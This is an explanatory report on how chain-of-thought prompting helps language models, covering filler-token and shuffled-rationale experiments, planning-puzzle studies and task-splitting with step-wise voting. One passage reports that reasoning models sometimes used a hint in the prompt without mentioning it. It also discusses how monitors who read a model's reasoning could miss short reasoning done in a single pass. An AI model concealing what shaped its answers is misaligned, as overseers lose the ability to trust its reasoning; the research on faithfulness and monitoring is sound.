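Training a model to answer directly did not make up for the missing steps in an earlier experiment that Kurtulush cites from the GSM8K paper. A six-billion-parameter model trained to give final answers without working solved 5.2% of the problems, compared with 20.6% when it wrote out its steps. This is evidence against the idea that models do badly at direct answering only because they have had little practice.

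### Worked examples with wrong reasoning

The best support for the habit account comes from experiments with worked examples. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the reasoning in the examples with invalid steps. Models still achieved more than 80–90% of the performance they reached with valid examples, depending on the measure. If models learned how to solve the problems from the examples, the invalid steps should have lowered performance much more.

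But the experiment changed only the examples. The models still wrote their own coherent reasoning for the new question, and their answers could depend on it. The result is good evidence that a worked example mainly prompts a model to use an ability it already has. The success of "Let's think step by step", which contains no example, supports the same conclusion. Neither finding explains why the model's answers improve once it starts writing.

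Wang and colleagues found that the steps in the examples had to be relevant to the question and in a sensible order, and that both mattered much more than valid logic. A model that imitates these examples will tend to write relevant steps in a usable order, as the computation account requires.

### Replacing the steps with dots

Early tests suggested that written reasoning does more than add tokens before the answer, because meaningless tokens didn't work as well. In their original 2022 experiments, Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots in place of its steps, and it did no better than when it answered directly. Later tests of GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gave the same result.

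Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that transformers can learn to use filler dots. They trained a small four-layer model to decide whether a list contains three items whose digits in each position add up to a multiple of 10. The items 75, 22 and 13 qualify, for example, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. On lists of twelve items, the model reached 100% accuracy with dots and 66%, close to guessing, without them.

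The dots helped because this task splits into independent parts. The model can add up a different pair of items at each dot, then check at the end whether any pair has a matching third. Repeated lookup doesn't split up this way, because each lookup needs the result of the one before. A dot can't carry that result back to the bottom layer, since it looks the same whatever the model calculated there. Pfau and colleagues confirm in their analysis that filler adds room for parallel work but cannot replace a long series of dependent steps.

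The model also needed special training to use filler dots. When it was trained only on dots, its accuracy stayed at about 71%. When its training included written solutions in which each step depended on earlier ones, it didn't learn to use the dots either. It succeeded only after training on solutions already divided into independent parts. Pfau and colleagues concluded that language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

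More capable models do benefit from filler, without any such training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put dots, numbers or letters between a question and its answer. The prompts included five examples that also contained filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
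| The last letter of the capital of an Indian state | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| A short chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The filler helped only when it came after the question, and scrambled sequences of numbers or letters helped less than orderly ones. The effect also appeared in Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, with its written reasoning turned off.

Brauer and colleagues then examined the filler positions with the logit lens, a method that converts a model's internal state at any point into the tokens it most resembles. On the tungsten question, this would show 74 (tungsten) at early positions, 6 (carbon) at later ones and their sum, 80, just before the answer. The researchers also copied the internal states at the filler positions from one question to another. The answer that fitted the copied states became much more likely, so the model was using what it had stored there.

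The gain on chains of equations is consistent with the claim that filler can't replace dependent steps, because those chains had only about four steps, which fit easily within the models' 60 or so layers. With dots as filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as they did without filler. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler seems to give the single-pass calculation more room, while writing lets the model start again from the bottom layer. The researchers compared these patterns by eye on one task, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

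These results weaken one argument for the computation account, since some of the gain from a rationale may come from the extra tokens rather than their content. That part of the gain is probably small for long problems. In results that Brauer and colleagues cite, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that link three facts rose from 18% to 34% with 300 counting tokens, so it still got about two-thirds of them wrong.

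### Shuffling a finished rationale

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, tested the context account directly. They had one model write a rationale for each question, altered the rationale, then gave it to a model as if that model had written it and asked for the final answer. The table shows the accuracy of one combination of models on 1,500 MMLU-Pro questions. The apple problem from the start of the report illustrates each alteration.

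| What the model received | Illustration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No rationale | – | 49.9% |
| Full rationale | 20 of the 23 apples went on lunch, which leaves 3. With 6 more there are 9. | 84.2% |
| Sentences shuffled | With 6 more there are 9. 20 of the 23 apples went on lunch, which leaves 3. | 83.5% |
| Blocks of three words shuffled | 6 more there 20 of the leaves 3. With are 9. on lunch, which 23 apples went | 78.3% |
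| All words shuffled | lunch, 9. the more apples 3. 20 With which are of 23 there leaves 6 on went | 69.6% |

Shuffling the sentences reduced the gain by less than one percentage point. Even shuffling individual words left more than half of the gain, and keeping groups of three words together recovered much of the rest. Seven other combinations of models, from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, showed the same general pattern.

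Wang and Wei found that Wikipedia passages on the same topic and of similar length gave almost no gain, so being on topic is not enough. Removing sentences such as "therefore the answer is C" made little or no difference on the three multiple-choice sets, so the model wasn't just copying a stated conclusion. When the researchers shuffled the questions instead, they had to keep much longer blocks intact to preserve accuracy, so models don't handle all shuffled text equally well.

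They conclude that a fixed rationale helps mainly through its words and short phrases, and hardly at all through the order of its argument. That is reasonable for a model that receives a finished rationale, but it doesn't show that the reasoning was unnecessary, because a finished rationale already contains the results of the reasoning. The sentence "With 6 more there are 9" supplies the 9 wherever it appears, but the model that wrote it needed the 3 before it could add the 6.

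Wang and Wei make claims only about the moment when a model uses the rationale, so this limits what others can infer from their study but is not an error in it. Order barely mattered here, where the steps were already written, but it did matter in the worked examples, which models imitated while writing new steps. The computation account predicts both results.

### Testing whether the answer depends on the steps

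A more direct approach is to interfere with a rationale and see whether the answer changes. In a truncation test, researchers cut the rationale short and make the model answer from what is left. In an edited-step test, they change something in it. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proposes comparing a direct answer with four kinds of rationale for the same question. In the lookup example, with one lookup still to go, the comparison might look like this:

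| What comes before the answer | Text | Answer if the model uses the text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | Often wrong |
| The model's own steps | Whatever it wrote | Right if the steps are right |
| Correct steps | 1, 7, 5, 0, 3, 8, 6 | 2 |
| Steps with one small error | 1, 7, 5, 0, 3, 8, 9 | 4 |
| Irrelevant text of the same length | Seven unrelated words | No better than with nothing |

The row with the small error is the most informative, because a model will answer 4 if it continues from the written 9, and 2 if it ignores the steps or has already worked out the result internally.

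Tests of whether models use their written steps give mixed results. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on artificial calculation tasks, whose later results depended on the intermediate values in its rationale. The title compares those values to program variables, which store a number until a later line uses it. But Wang and Wei cite a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues in which models often ignored logical errors that the researchers had inserted into the models' rationales.

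When an error is inserted into a model's written steps and its answer doesn't change, the result is hard to interpret. The model may not have needed the steps, which would support the habit account, or it may have used them and corrected the error along the way. The test is more informative when the model can't recover the correct value from the rest of the text, but it can usually recalculate that value from the question.

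In a truncation test, Wang and Wei (2026) removed more and more of each rationale from the end, and accuracy fell almost in a straight line. This suggests that the useful information was not all in a concluding sentence, because accuracy would then have dropped sharply when that sentence was removed and changed little afterwards. However, the average could hide sharp drops on individual questions. One question might depend on a fact in the second sentence and another on a calculation in the ninth, and averaging many such questions would still produce a smooth line.

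Removing words from the rationales that matched the correct answer option reduced accuracy only slightly. Replacing them with words from a wrong option reduced accuracy more, but the model chose that wrong option only about 6–8% of the time. So the answers depended on what the rationale contained, but the model didn't simply pick whichever option the rationale mentioned. These edits changed words from the answer options, not intermediate numbers or deductions, so they provide little evidence about whether models carry intermediate results forward.

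Even when an answer depends on the written steps, the steps may leave out something else that influenced it. Brauer and colleagues summarise experiments in which researchers put a hint in the prompt and reasoning models sometimes used it without mentioning it. The models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time in some settings and much more often in others.

This difference matters to people who monitor AI systems by reading their reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that long serial reasoning in a standard transformer has to go through the written text, which makes it harder to hide. The argument doesn't cover reasoning short enough to fit into one forward pass, such as the decision to follow a hint.

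### Which account fits which task

The computation account fits long calculations, repeated lookups and other problems in which each step depends on the one before. It explains why accuracy on direct answers falls as the number of steps rises, and why filler dots can't fully replace written steps. It also explains why the benefit depends on the model, since a model that has learned to do four steps in a single pass doesn't have to write them down.

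The context account works better for questions that depend on knowledge. Wang and Wei's figures allow a rough comparison of how much of a full rationale's gain remains when all its words are shuffled. For one combination of models, the share was 70% on medical exam questions, 55% on MMLU-Pro and 36% on hard math problems. It was also lower on hard math than on MMLU-Pro for five other combinations. Shuffling the numbers and symbols in a calculation removes much of what made it useful, whereas medical terms can still point to a diagnosis when they are out of order.

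The effects of computation and context are hard to separate when a model has to link two facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports on models, including GPT-4o, trained on invented facts. One fact might name a fictional person's spouse, and another the city where that spouse was born. When the models had to answer immediately, they failed to combine two invented facts, but they could succeed when one was real. Writing down the spouse's name would both put a fact into the text and complete the first of two dependent steps.

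The habit account is mainly about the prompt. It explains why one short sentence or a flawed example is enough to make a model write steps, and why the same sentence does little for a model that already writes them without being asked. It may also fully explain many of the rationales models write for everyday common-sense questions, where accuracy is about the same with or without them.

These experiments suggest that prompts should ask for different things on different tasks. In a long calculation, the model should write every intermediate result in order so that it doesn't have to redo the earlier work in a single pass. For a factual question, a list of the relevant facts might help as much as a full argument, although none of the experiments compared the two directly.

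## Whether a demonstrated method carries over to unfamiliar problems

A worked example may mostly prompt a model to use a method it already has, but a user who writes out a procedure usually also wants the model to follow it on problems that are larger than the example or worded differently. Models from 2024 often failed to do this when tested on puzzles. Newer models solve much larger versions of the same puzzles, often without a demonstration, but they still fail on some that require long solutions.

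### Teaching GPT-4 to stack blocks

Blocksworld is a standard test problem in automated planning. Blocks stand on a table, alone or in stacks, and the solver must rearrange them into a given configuration by moving one block at a time from the top of a stack. One method that always works is to put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. The resulting plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one.

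Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether models could learn such methods from a prompt in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*. They used GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old. Their main comparison used a very easy version of the problem, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. If the goal is A on B on C, the model only has to put B on C and then A on B. The examples in the prompt had stacks of two or three blocks, and the 261 test problems required stacks of three to 20.

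The table runs from the most general prompt to the most specific.

| Prompt | Problems its method covers | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | – | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | Any | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Examples that justify each action | Any formal planning problem | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Examples that unstack everything, then rebuild | Any Blocksworld problem | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
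| Examples that stack blocks from the table | Only problems like the test problems | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

Examples that showed plans without any reasoning gave between 6% and 18%, so the written method made a real difference.

A fairly general method could help, as long as it was a method for Blocksworld. The unstack-and-rebuild prompt gave GPT-4 most of the large gain, and with Claude 3 Opus it beat the narrower prompt by almost 13 points. Stechly and colleagues conclude that only the most specific prompt came close to the large gain, which is a stronger claim than their figures support.

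Accuracy fell sharply under every prompt as the stacks of blocks grew, and the demonstrations helped little beyond a handful of blocks. This is the stronger evidence that the model had not learned the method, because the same method works for three blocks and for 20. Taking a majority vote among the model's answers made the results worse. An ordinary planning program solved every problem.

### Coin flips, letters and arithmetic

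The results might have been specific to Blocksworld, so the team also tested GPT-4-Turbo on three simpler kinds of task. In the first, a coin starts heads up, several people each flip it or leave it alone, and the model must say which side is up at the end.

| Task | Plain question | "Let's think step by step" | Examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track a coin | 56.4% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
| Join the last letters of several words | 10.0% | 52.5% | 51.1% |
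| Join the last vowels instead | 5.8% | – | 27.0% |
| Join the first letter of word one, the second of word two, and so on | 1.8% | – | 26.0% |
| Simplify a nested expression of one-digit numbers | 24.1% | 56.1% | 50.4% |

The demonstrated method carried over well to longer problems only on the coin task. With examples, the model made no mistakes on coin problems of up to four steps, and its accuracy first dropped below 90% at 31 steps. On the letter and arithmetic tasks, the gain shrank quickly as problems grew. The model's wrong answers to long letter problems still tended to contain the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. Stechly and colleagues take this as a sign that the examples changed the style of the output without teaching the procedure.

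They also tested whether small mistakes were simply adding up. Their arithmetic problems use only 118 different one-digit sums, and five models got all of them right when given one at a time. They infer from this that the models failed to learn the algorithm. However, simplifying a long expression also requires finding the innermost bracket and copying everything else correctly, and the isolated sums test neither skill.

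### Small models trained on two operations

It is hard to tell whether a commercial model has learned a method or copied a pattern, because outsiders don't know what was in its training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch. The models saw only strings of letters and two operations. "Rotate" moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and "shift" moves the first letter to the end. Here is how three combinations would work on the string COLD:

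| Combination | Correct working |
|---|---|
| Rotate, then shift | COLD → PBYQ → BYQP |
| Shift, then rotate | COLD → OLDC → BYQP |
| Shift twice | COLD → OLDC → LDCO |

The models solved 100% of the problems that used combinations from their training. When trained on every combination except "shift twice", they solved 0.01% of the "shift twice" problems. They wrote the correct intermediate string and then a wrong answer, apparently because they continued with a similar combination they had been trained on. In the example, that would mean going from OLDC to BYQP. Models trained only on "rotate, then shift" answered every "shift, then rotate" problem correctly, because both orders end at the same string, but their working was wrong.

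Other changes caused similar failures:

- **Length:** Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Models trained on one number of steps failed on other numbers.
- **Format:** Inserting, deleting or replacing tokens in the question lowered accuracy. Insertions did the most damage, and errors in the string or the operations mattered more than errors elsewhere.

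The models had trouble with new combinations, but they adapted quickly in a further round of training in which the missing kind made up about 0.015% of the data.

Zhao and colleagues call chain-of-thought reasoning a "mirage" that depends on how closely a question resembles the training data. They support this with a theorem about loss, a numerical penalty for wrong output:

expected loss on new problems ≤ average loss in training + 2 × B × distance + a term that shrinks with more training data

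B is the largest possible loss, and the distance runs from 0 for identical kinds of problem to 1 for kinds with no overlap. The theorem sets only an upper limit on the loss, so it can't be used to show that a model must fail on unfamiliar problems. Once the distance passes one half, the limit is above B and rules out no possible loss.

These models may not be representative of large ones. They had between 62,000 and three billion parameters, and training on three combinations of two operations does little to teach a model how to combine operations in general, whereas commercial models are trained on an enormous variety of problems. To address this concern, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on the same sort of data and found similar trends. This partly answers the point about size, but narrow fine-tuning may itself teach a narrow habit. They also acknowledge that nobody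 outside the companies can measure how much a question differs from a commercial model's training data.

Small models don't always fail abruptly on problems larger than those they trained on. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) describes a version of T5, a small model already trained on ordinary text, that learned block puzzles of sizes 1 to 7. Its accuracy declined gradually on sizes 8 to 10.

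### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple raised the same question about reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on Blocks World and three other puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** Move *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
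- **Checker Jumping:** Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty space. Checkers move only forward, by sliding or by jumping over one of the other colour. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** Take *n* actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is present.

Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, and reasoning models did better on medium ones. On larger puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to about zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the accuracy of reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

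The most relevant experiment gave models the solution method in the prompt, so they only had to carry out the steps. In both Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size as it did without the method.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, blamed the experiment's design. River Crossing with six or more pairs has no solution if the boat holds three people, so models had lost marks for not solving unsolvable puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general rule that, with *n* pairs and a boat for *k* people, a solution exists only if *k* is at least 4 or *n* is at most 2*k* − 1. Lawsen also pointed out that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens can write out the full solution for only about 12 disks. When asked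 instead for a short program that solves 15 disks, the same kinds of models did very well, though Lawsen ran few trials.

Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this. Their revised paper drops River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But most failures happened well below those sizes. Models failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, which takes 255 moves, the first mistake came at around move 40. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came before the token limit and suggests that models stopped early on their own, but that can't explain a mistake at around move 40. The Decoder reported a similar result from a retest that split Tower of Hanoi into smaller tasks. This approach worked with up to seven disks and failed with eight.

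The program shows that a model can state the method, which is different from carrying it out by hand. For a user who only needs the answer, the program is the better choice. Failing by hand also doesn't prove that a solver can't reason. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* agrees with the Apple team but notes that many people make mistakes with eight disks too.

### How small mistakes become a collapse

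A sudden drop in accuracy looks like a model running out of understanding, but occasional slips can produce the same curve. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, its chance of getting *L* moves right in a row is *p* to the power *L*:

| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 7 disks (127 moves) | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 28% | 8% | 0.003% |
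| 99.9% | 97% | 88% | 77% | 36% |

In the top row, adding three disks lowers accuracy from 73% to 8%, although the model is equally accurate on every move. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports results that fit this kind of explanation. Its test used ten disks with random labels so that models couldn't recite a memorised solution, and accuracy still collapsed as the number of requested moves grew.

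DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from its sampling, so random slips aren't the whole explanation. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a likely reason in the Checker Jumping puzzle, which they report in *LEAD*. They put the solution method in the prompt and asked for one move at a time, with the resulting board. The models made almost no mistakes on most steps but were wrong more than half the time on a few. They often chose the right move and then miscopied the board, dropping or adding a checker in a long row of identical ones.

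This led to a strange pattern in GPT-5.2, which ran at low reasoning effort and took a vote on each move:

| Checkers of each colour | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves needed | 195 | 224 | 255 | 288 | 323 |
| Puzzles solved with voting | 20% | 100% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Puzzles solved with voting and lookahead | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The model solves 16 checkers 96% of the time, so it can follow the method, and its failure at 15 must have a more specific cause. Lookahead, which has the model write several future moves when its votes disagree, got it past most of the hard steps. But it used many tokens, about 44 million for a solution with 17 checkers.

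### What newer models can do

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested newer models on 360 new problems from eight planning domains, including Blocksworld. The prompts gave two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. The researchers also replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which leaves the logic of a problem unchanged.

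| Solver | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner tested | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 Blocksworld problems, which had up to 477 blocks. The best conventional planner solved 29 within its 30-minute limit. Gemini's prompt contained no Blocksworld example, but the model often unstacked all the blocks and rebuilt from the table, which is the method Stechly and colleagues had tried to teach GPT-4.

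The claims that language models can't solve simple planning problems, or can't solve them once the names are changed, are therefore out of date, as are the low Blocksworld scores from 2024. Familiarity still helps a little. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, even with random names. But it lost only seven problems in total across the four domains it never recognised, and seven across the other four, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

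Performance varies widely between models and puzzles. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports an average of about 97% for Gemini 3 Flash on four sets of planning problems, while GPT-5.4 did much worse without a special planning system. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, keeping each puzzle's prompt fixed as the difficulty rose. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did well on River Crossing throughout, but every model failed the hardest water-jug problems, and success on one puzzle didn't predict success on another. Utsho and colleagues interpret abrupt drops as signs of shallow pattern matching, but the *p* to the power *L* formula in their own paper predicts such drops even for a model that follows the right method.

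These results leave the original question partly open. Gemini 3.1 Pro probably learned its Blocksworld method in training, so its success doesn't show that a prompt can teach a new one. GPT-5.2 did follow a written method for hundreds of moves, but Pushkin and Abbé didn't test it without the method.

### A test for your own prompt

A user can check whether a demonstration carries over by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the problems. Suppose a delivery company's prompt includes a worked example that schedules four deliveries. The company could run each set of problems below with and without that example. The figures are invented.

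| Problems | Without the example | With the example | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four deliveries, new details | 50% | 90% | 40 |
| Four deliveries, names replaced by codes | 45% | 85% | 40 |
| Eight deliveries | 40% | 75% | 35 |
| Sixteen deliveries | 20% | 25% | 5 |

The gain from the example matters more here than the accuracy, because longer problems are usually harder with any prompt. The example works with unfamiliar names and up to about eight deliveries. For 16 deliveries, the company should split the schedule or have the model write a program. Least-to-most prompting, which has a model solve easier sub-questions first, is the best-known method whose demonstrations carry over to longer problems.

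If the gain disappears when only the names in the problem change, the prompt probably depends on familiar wording. If the model does equally well without the example, the company can leave it out. Rewording the instructions is a separate test because it changes the prompt, not the problem.

The Apple dispute suggests checking before the test that every problem has a solution and that a full answer fits within the output limit. When an answer is wrong, it helps to find the first wrong step. A model that uses the right method but miscopies a delivery time needs shorter problems or a program, while one that starts with the wrong method may need a clearer example.

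## Splitting a task into parts and keeping track of them

A model that can schedule 8 deliveries but not 16 may manage 16 if it works on a few at a time. The model can divide the task itself, a person can write the split in advance, or software can pass each part to a new model call. Splitting has let a small model make a million correct moves in a row on a puzzle. It has helped only a little on ordinary word problems, and a team of agents can skip checks that a single agent would have made.

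### Four ways to split a problem

Researchers proposed the basic methods in 2022 and 2023, for models without built-in reasoning.

| Method | How the parts are chosen | How the model solves them |
|---|---|---|
| Least-to-most | The model lists all the sub-problems first, imitating examples. | It solves them in order, usually in separate calls, with the earlier answers in view. |
| Self-ask | The model asks one follow-up question at a time. | It answers each question before asking the next, in the same text. |
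| Plan-then-solve | The model writes a plan. | It carries out the plan in the same response. |
| Decomposed prompting | One prompt produces the next sub-question. | Software sends each sub-question to a separate prompt, or to a tool such as a search engine. |

A model may correctly state that Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein* and that she was born in 1797, yet fail to give the birth year of *Frankenstein*'s author. In 2022, Press and colleagues measured how often GPT-3 models failed in this way and called this rate the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found the same gap in newer models. Self-ask addresses this weakness by having the model write and answer "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" and then "When was Mary Shelley born?", so that each question requires only one fact.

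### Least-to-most prompting on longer commands

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested their method on SCAN, a set of simple English commands that a model must translate into actions. They used its hardest version, in which the test commands need longer action sequences than the training commands. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model first lists the parts and then translates them in order:

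| Sub-problem | Translation |
|---|---|
| look right | Turn right, look |
| look around right | The answer to "look right", four times |
| look around right thrice | The answer to "look around right", three times |
| walk twice | Walk, walk |

Joining the last two answers gives the full sequence of 26 actions.

OpenAI's code-davinci-002 translated 99.7% of the commands correctly with least-to-most prompting and 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting. Both prompts contained the same 14 worked translations, and the least-to-most method added eight examples of how to split a command. Chain-of-thought prompting required the model to translate the whole long command in one response, while each least-to-most call added only a little to an answer the model already had, so no call was much harder than the examples.

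This was a striking result in 2022, but SCAN suits the method unusually well. A grammar of 20 rules generates all its commands, and Zhou and colleagues chose examples that covered the meaning of every kind of command. The model had to apply known rules to longer inputs, but not work out how to split an unfamiliar problem.

Least-to-most prompting also helped when the model had to join the last letters of 12 words. Its accuracy was 74.0%, compared with 31.8% for chain-of-thought prompting. Increasing the number of chain-of-thought examples from two to eight raised chain-of-thought accuracy only to 38.4%. Most of the least-to-most errors came from joining the letters. For example, when the model had to add "w" to "dte", it just wrote "dte".

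On GSM8K's grade-school math problems, the gain almost disappeared. A one-call version of least-to-most prompting raised accuracy from 60.9% to 62.4%. Accuracy rose from 39.1% to 45.2% on problems with five or more steps but fell slightly, from 76.7% to 74.5%, on those with two. When Zhou and colleagues split the problems by hand, the model could solve almost every one it had failed, so most of the difficulty was in finding the right sub-problems. That skill didn't transfer well. For instance, examples of splitting math problems didn't teach the model to split a question such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

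### Planning in one response or using separate calls

Plan-then-solve takes the least effort of the four methods because it changes only a sentence. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) replaced "Let's think step by step" with an instruction to understand the problem, devise a plan and carry it out. In a longer version, they also asked the model to extract the relevant variables and calculate intermediate results carefully. They tested both versions on a GPT-3 model.

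| Prompt | Average on six math sets | GSM8K | GSM8K, vote over ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 70.4% | 56.4% | 70.7% |
| Plan, then solve | 72.9% | 58.2% | – |
| Plan, then solve, with detailed instructions | 76.7% | 59.3% | 73.7% |

On GSM8K, the detailed plan added about three points and the vote added about 14. Part of the plan's advantage may come from choosing the best wording. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, three versions of the detailed prompt scored 42.9%, 43.7% and 46.0%, and the main results use the highest, while the step-by-step prompt had only one wording.

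The researchers also classified the errors on 100 GSM8K problems. The detailed prompt reduced missing steps from 12 problems to seven and calculation errors from seven to five. But 27 answers were wrong because the model misunderstood the problem, the same number as before, and a plan based on a misreading will also be wrong. A visible plan is weak evidence that planning helped. The shorter prompt produced one in 90 of 100 responses that the researchers checked, but in the error analysis it gave only three more right answers than "Let's think step by step".

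*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a model does better when each step of a procedure has its own call than when one prompt contains all the steps. In one task, the model had to take the letter at a given position in each of several words and join the letters. One prompt split the text into words, another listed each word's letters with their positions, another picked the right letter, and the last joined the results. The researchers compared this with a single chain-of-thought prompt that included all these steps. The separate calls stayed close to 100% accurate as the input grew to five words, while the single prompt became noticeably less accurate.

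Both versions used the same steps, so this comparison is better evidence for separate calls than a comparison with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of separate calls, since each small prompt also had its own examples and may have taught its step better.

Separate calls make it easier to find and replace the part that fails, but the result can be misleading unless someone checks which part failed. In another experiment, Khot and colleagues added a second call that read the model's rationale and extracted the final answer. Accuracy rose from 36% to 50.6% on GSM8K and from 78% to 95% on MultiArith. This gain came from answer format, because the second call did none of the math and only found answers that the usual text-matching program had missed.

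### How errors add up

By the same arithmetic as in the puzzle experiments, a model with 99% accuracy per step completes 100 steps without an error 36.6% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Now suppose it tries each step three times and software takes the majority answer. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least two of the three tries are right is:

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997

Over 100 steps, the success rate becomes about 97%.

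The vote has to take place at each step. If the model wrote out complete 1,000-step solutions, only about one in 23,000 would be right throughout, and there would be almost no correct solutions to vote for.

These calculations assume that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports experiments in which real models' accuracy changed over a long task and the models sometimes corrected their mistakes, so the figures are only a guide.

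The larger problem is that errors often aren't independent. Some steps are hard for a model every time it tries them. In both rows below, the average accuracy per step is 99%:

| Accuracy on the 100 steps | Success with one try per step | Success with a three-way vote |
|---|---|---|
| 99% on every step | 36.6% | 97.1% |
| 99.9% on 99 steps and 10% on the other | 9.1% | 2.8% |

In the second row, voting makes the result worse because most of the votes on the hard step are wrong. This is why GPT-5.2 failed to solve the 15-checker puzzle even with voting.

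Voting on the parts can't repair a wrong split. Suppose a model splits 80% of problems correctly and then completes all the parts correctly 97% of the time. Unless a wrong split happens to give the right answer, the model will solve about 78% of the problems, and better voting can raise that to at most 80%.

Splitting a task can even add errors. A model that solves a task in one response 90% of the time might solve each of five parts 97% of the time, which gives 86% overall. Each part would need to be about 98% accurate to match the single response.

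### A million moves without an error

The strongest result for splitting a task comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). Its system, MAKER, used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

The model made one move per call. It received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position. The strategy was to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Software passed the new position to the next call, so the model never had to read a long history of moves.

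At each step, the software kept sampling until one answer had *k* more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability *p* and all its errors produce the same wrong answer, then:

chance of choosing the right answer = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ)

If each try is 99.9% accurate, requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of completing all the moves, and requiring a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per step.

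The software also discarded responses that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. About 1 in 1,000 short responses was wrong, compared with around 1 in 10 of those over roughly 700 tokens. An earlier version had tried to repair badly formatted answers. Discarding them instead left fewer steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, which suggests that a formatting mistake was often a sign of confused reasoning.

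MAKER made every move correctly. Most steps needed only a few votes, but one took 18, and some of the responses on that step misread which end of a list was the top of a stack. In Meyerson and colleagues' published examples, two responses chose the same wrong move but wrote down different resulting positions, so they counted as votes for different answers.

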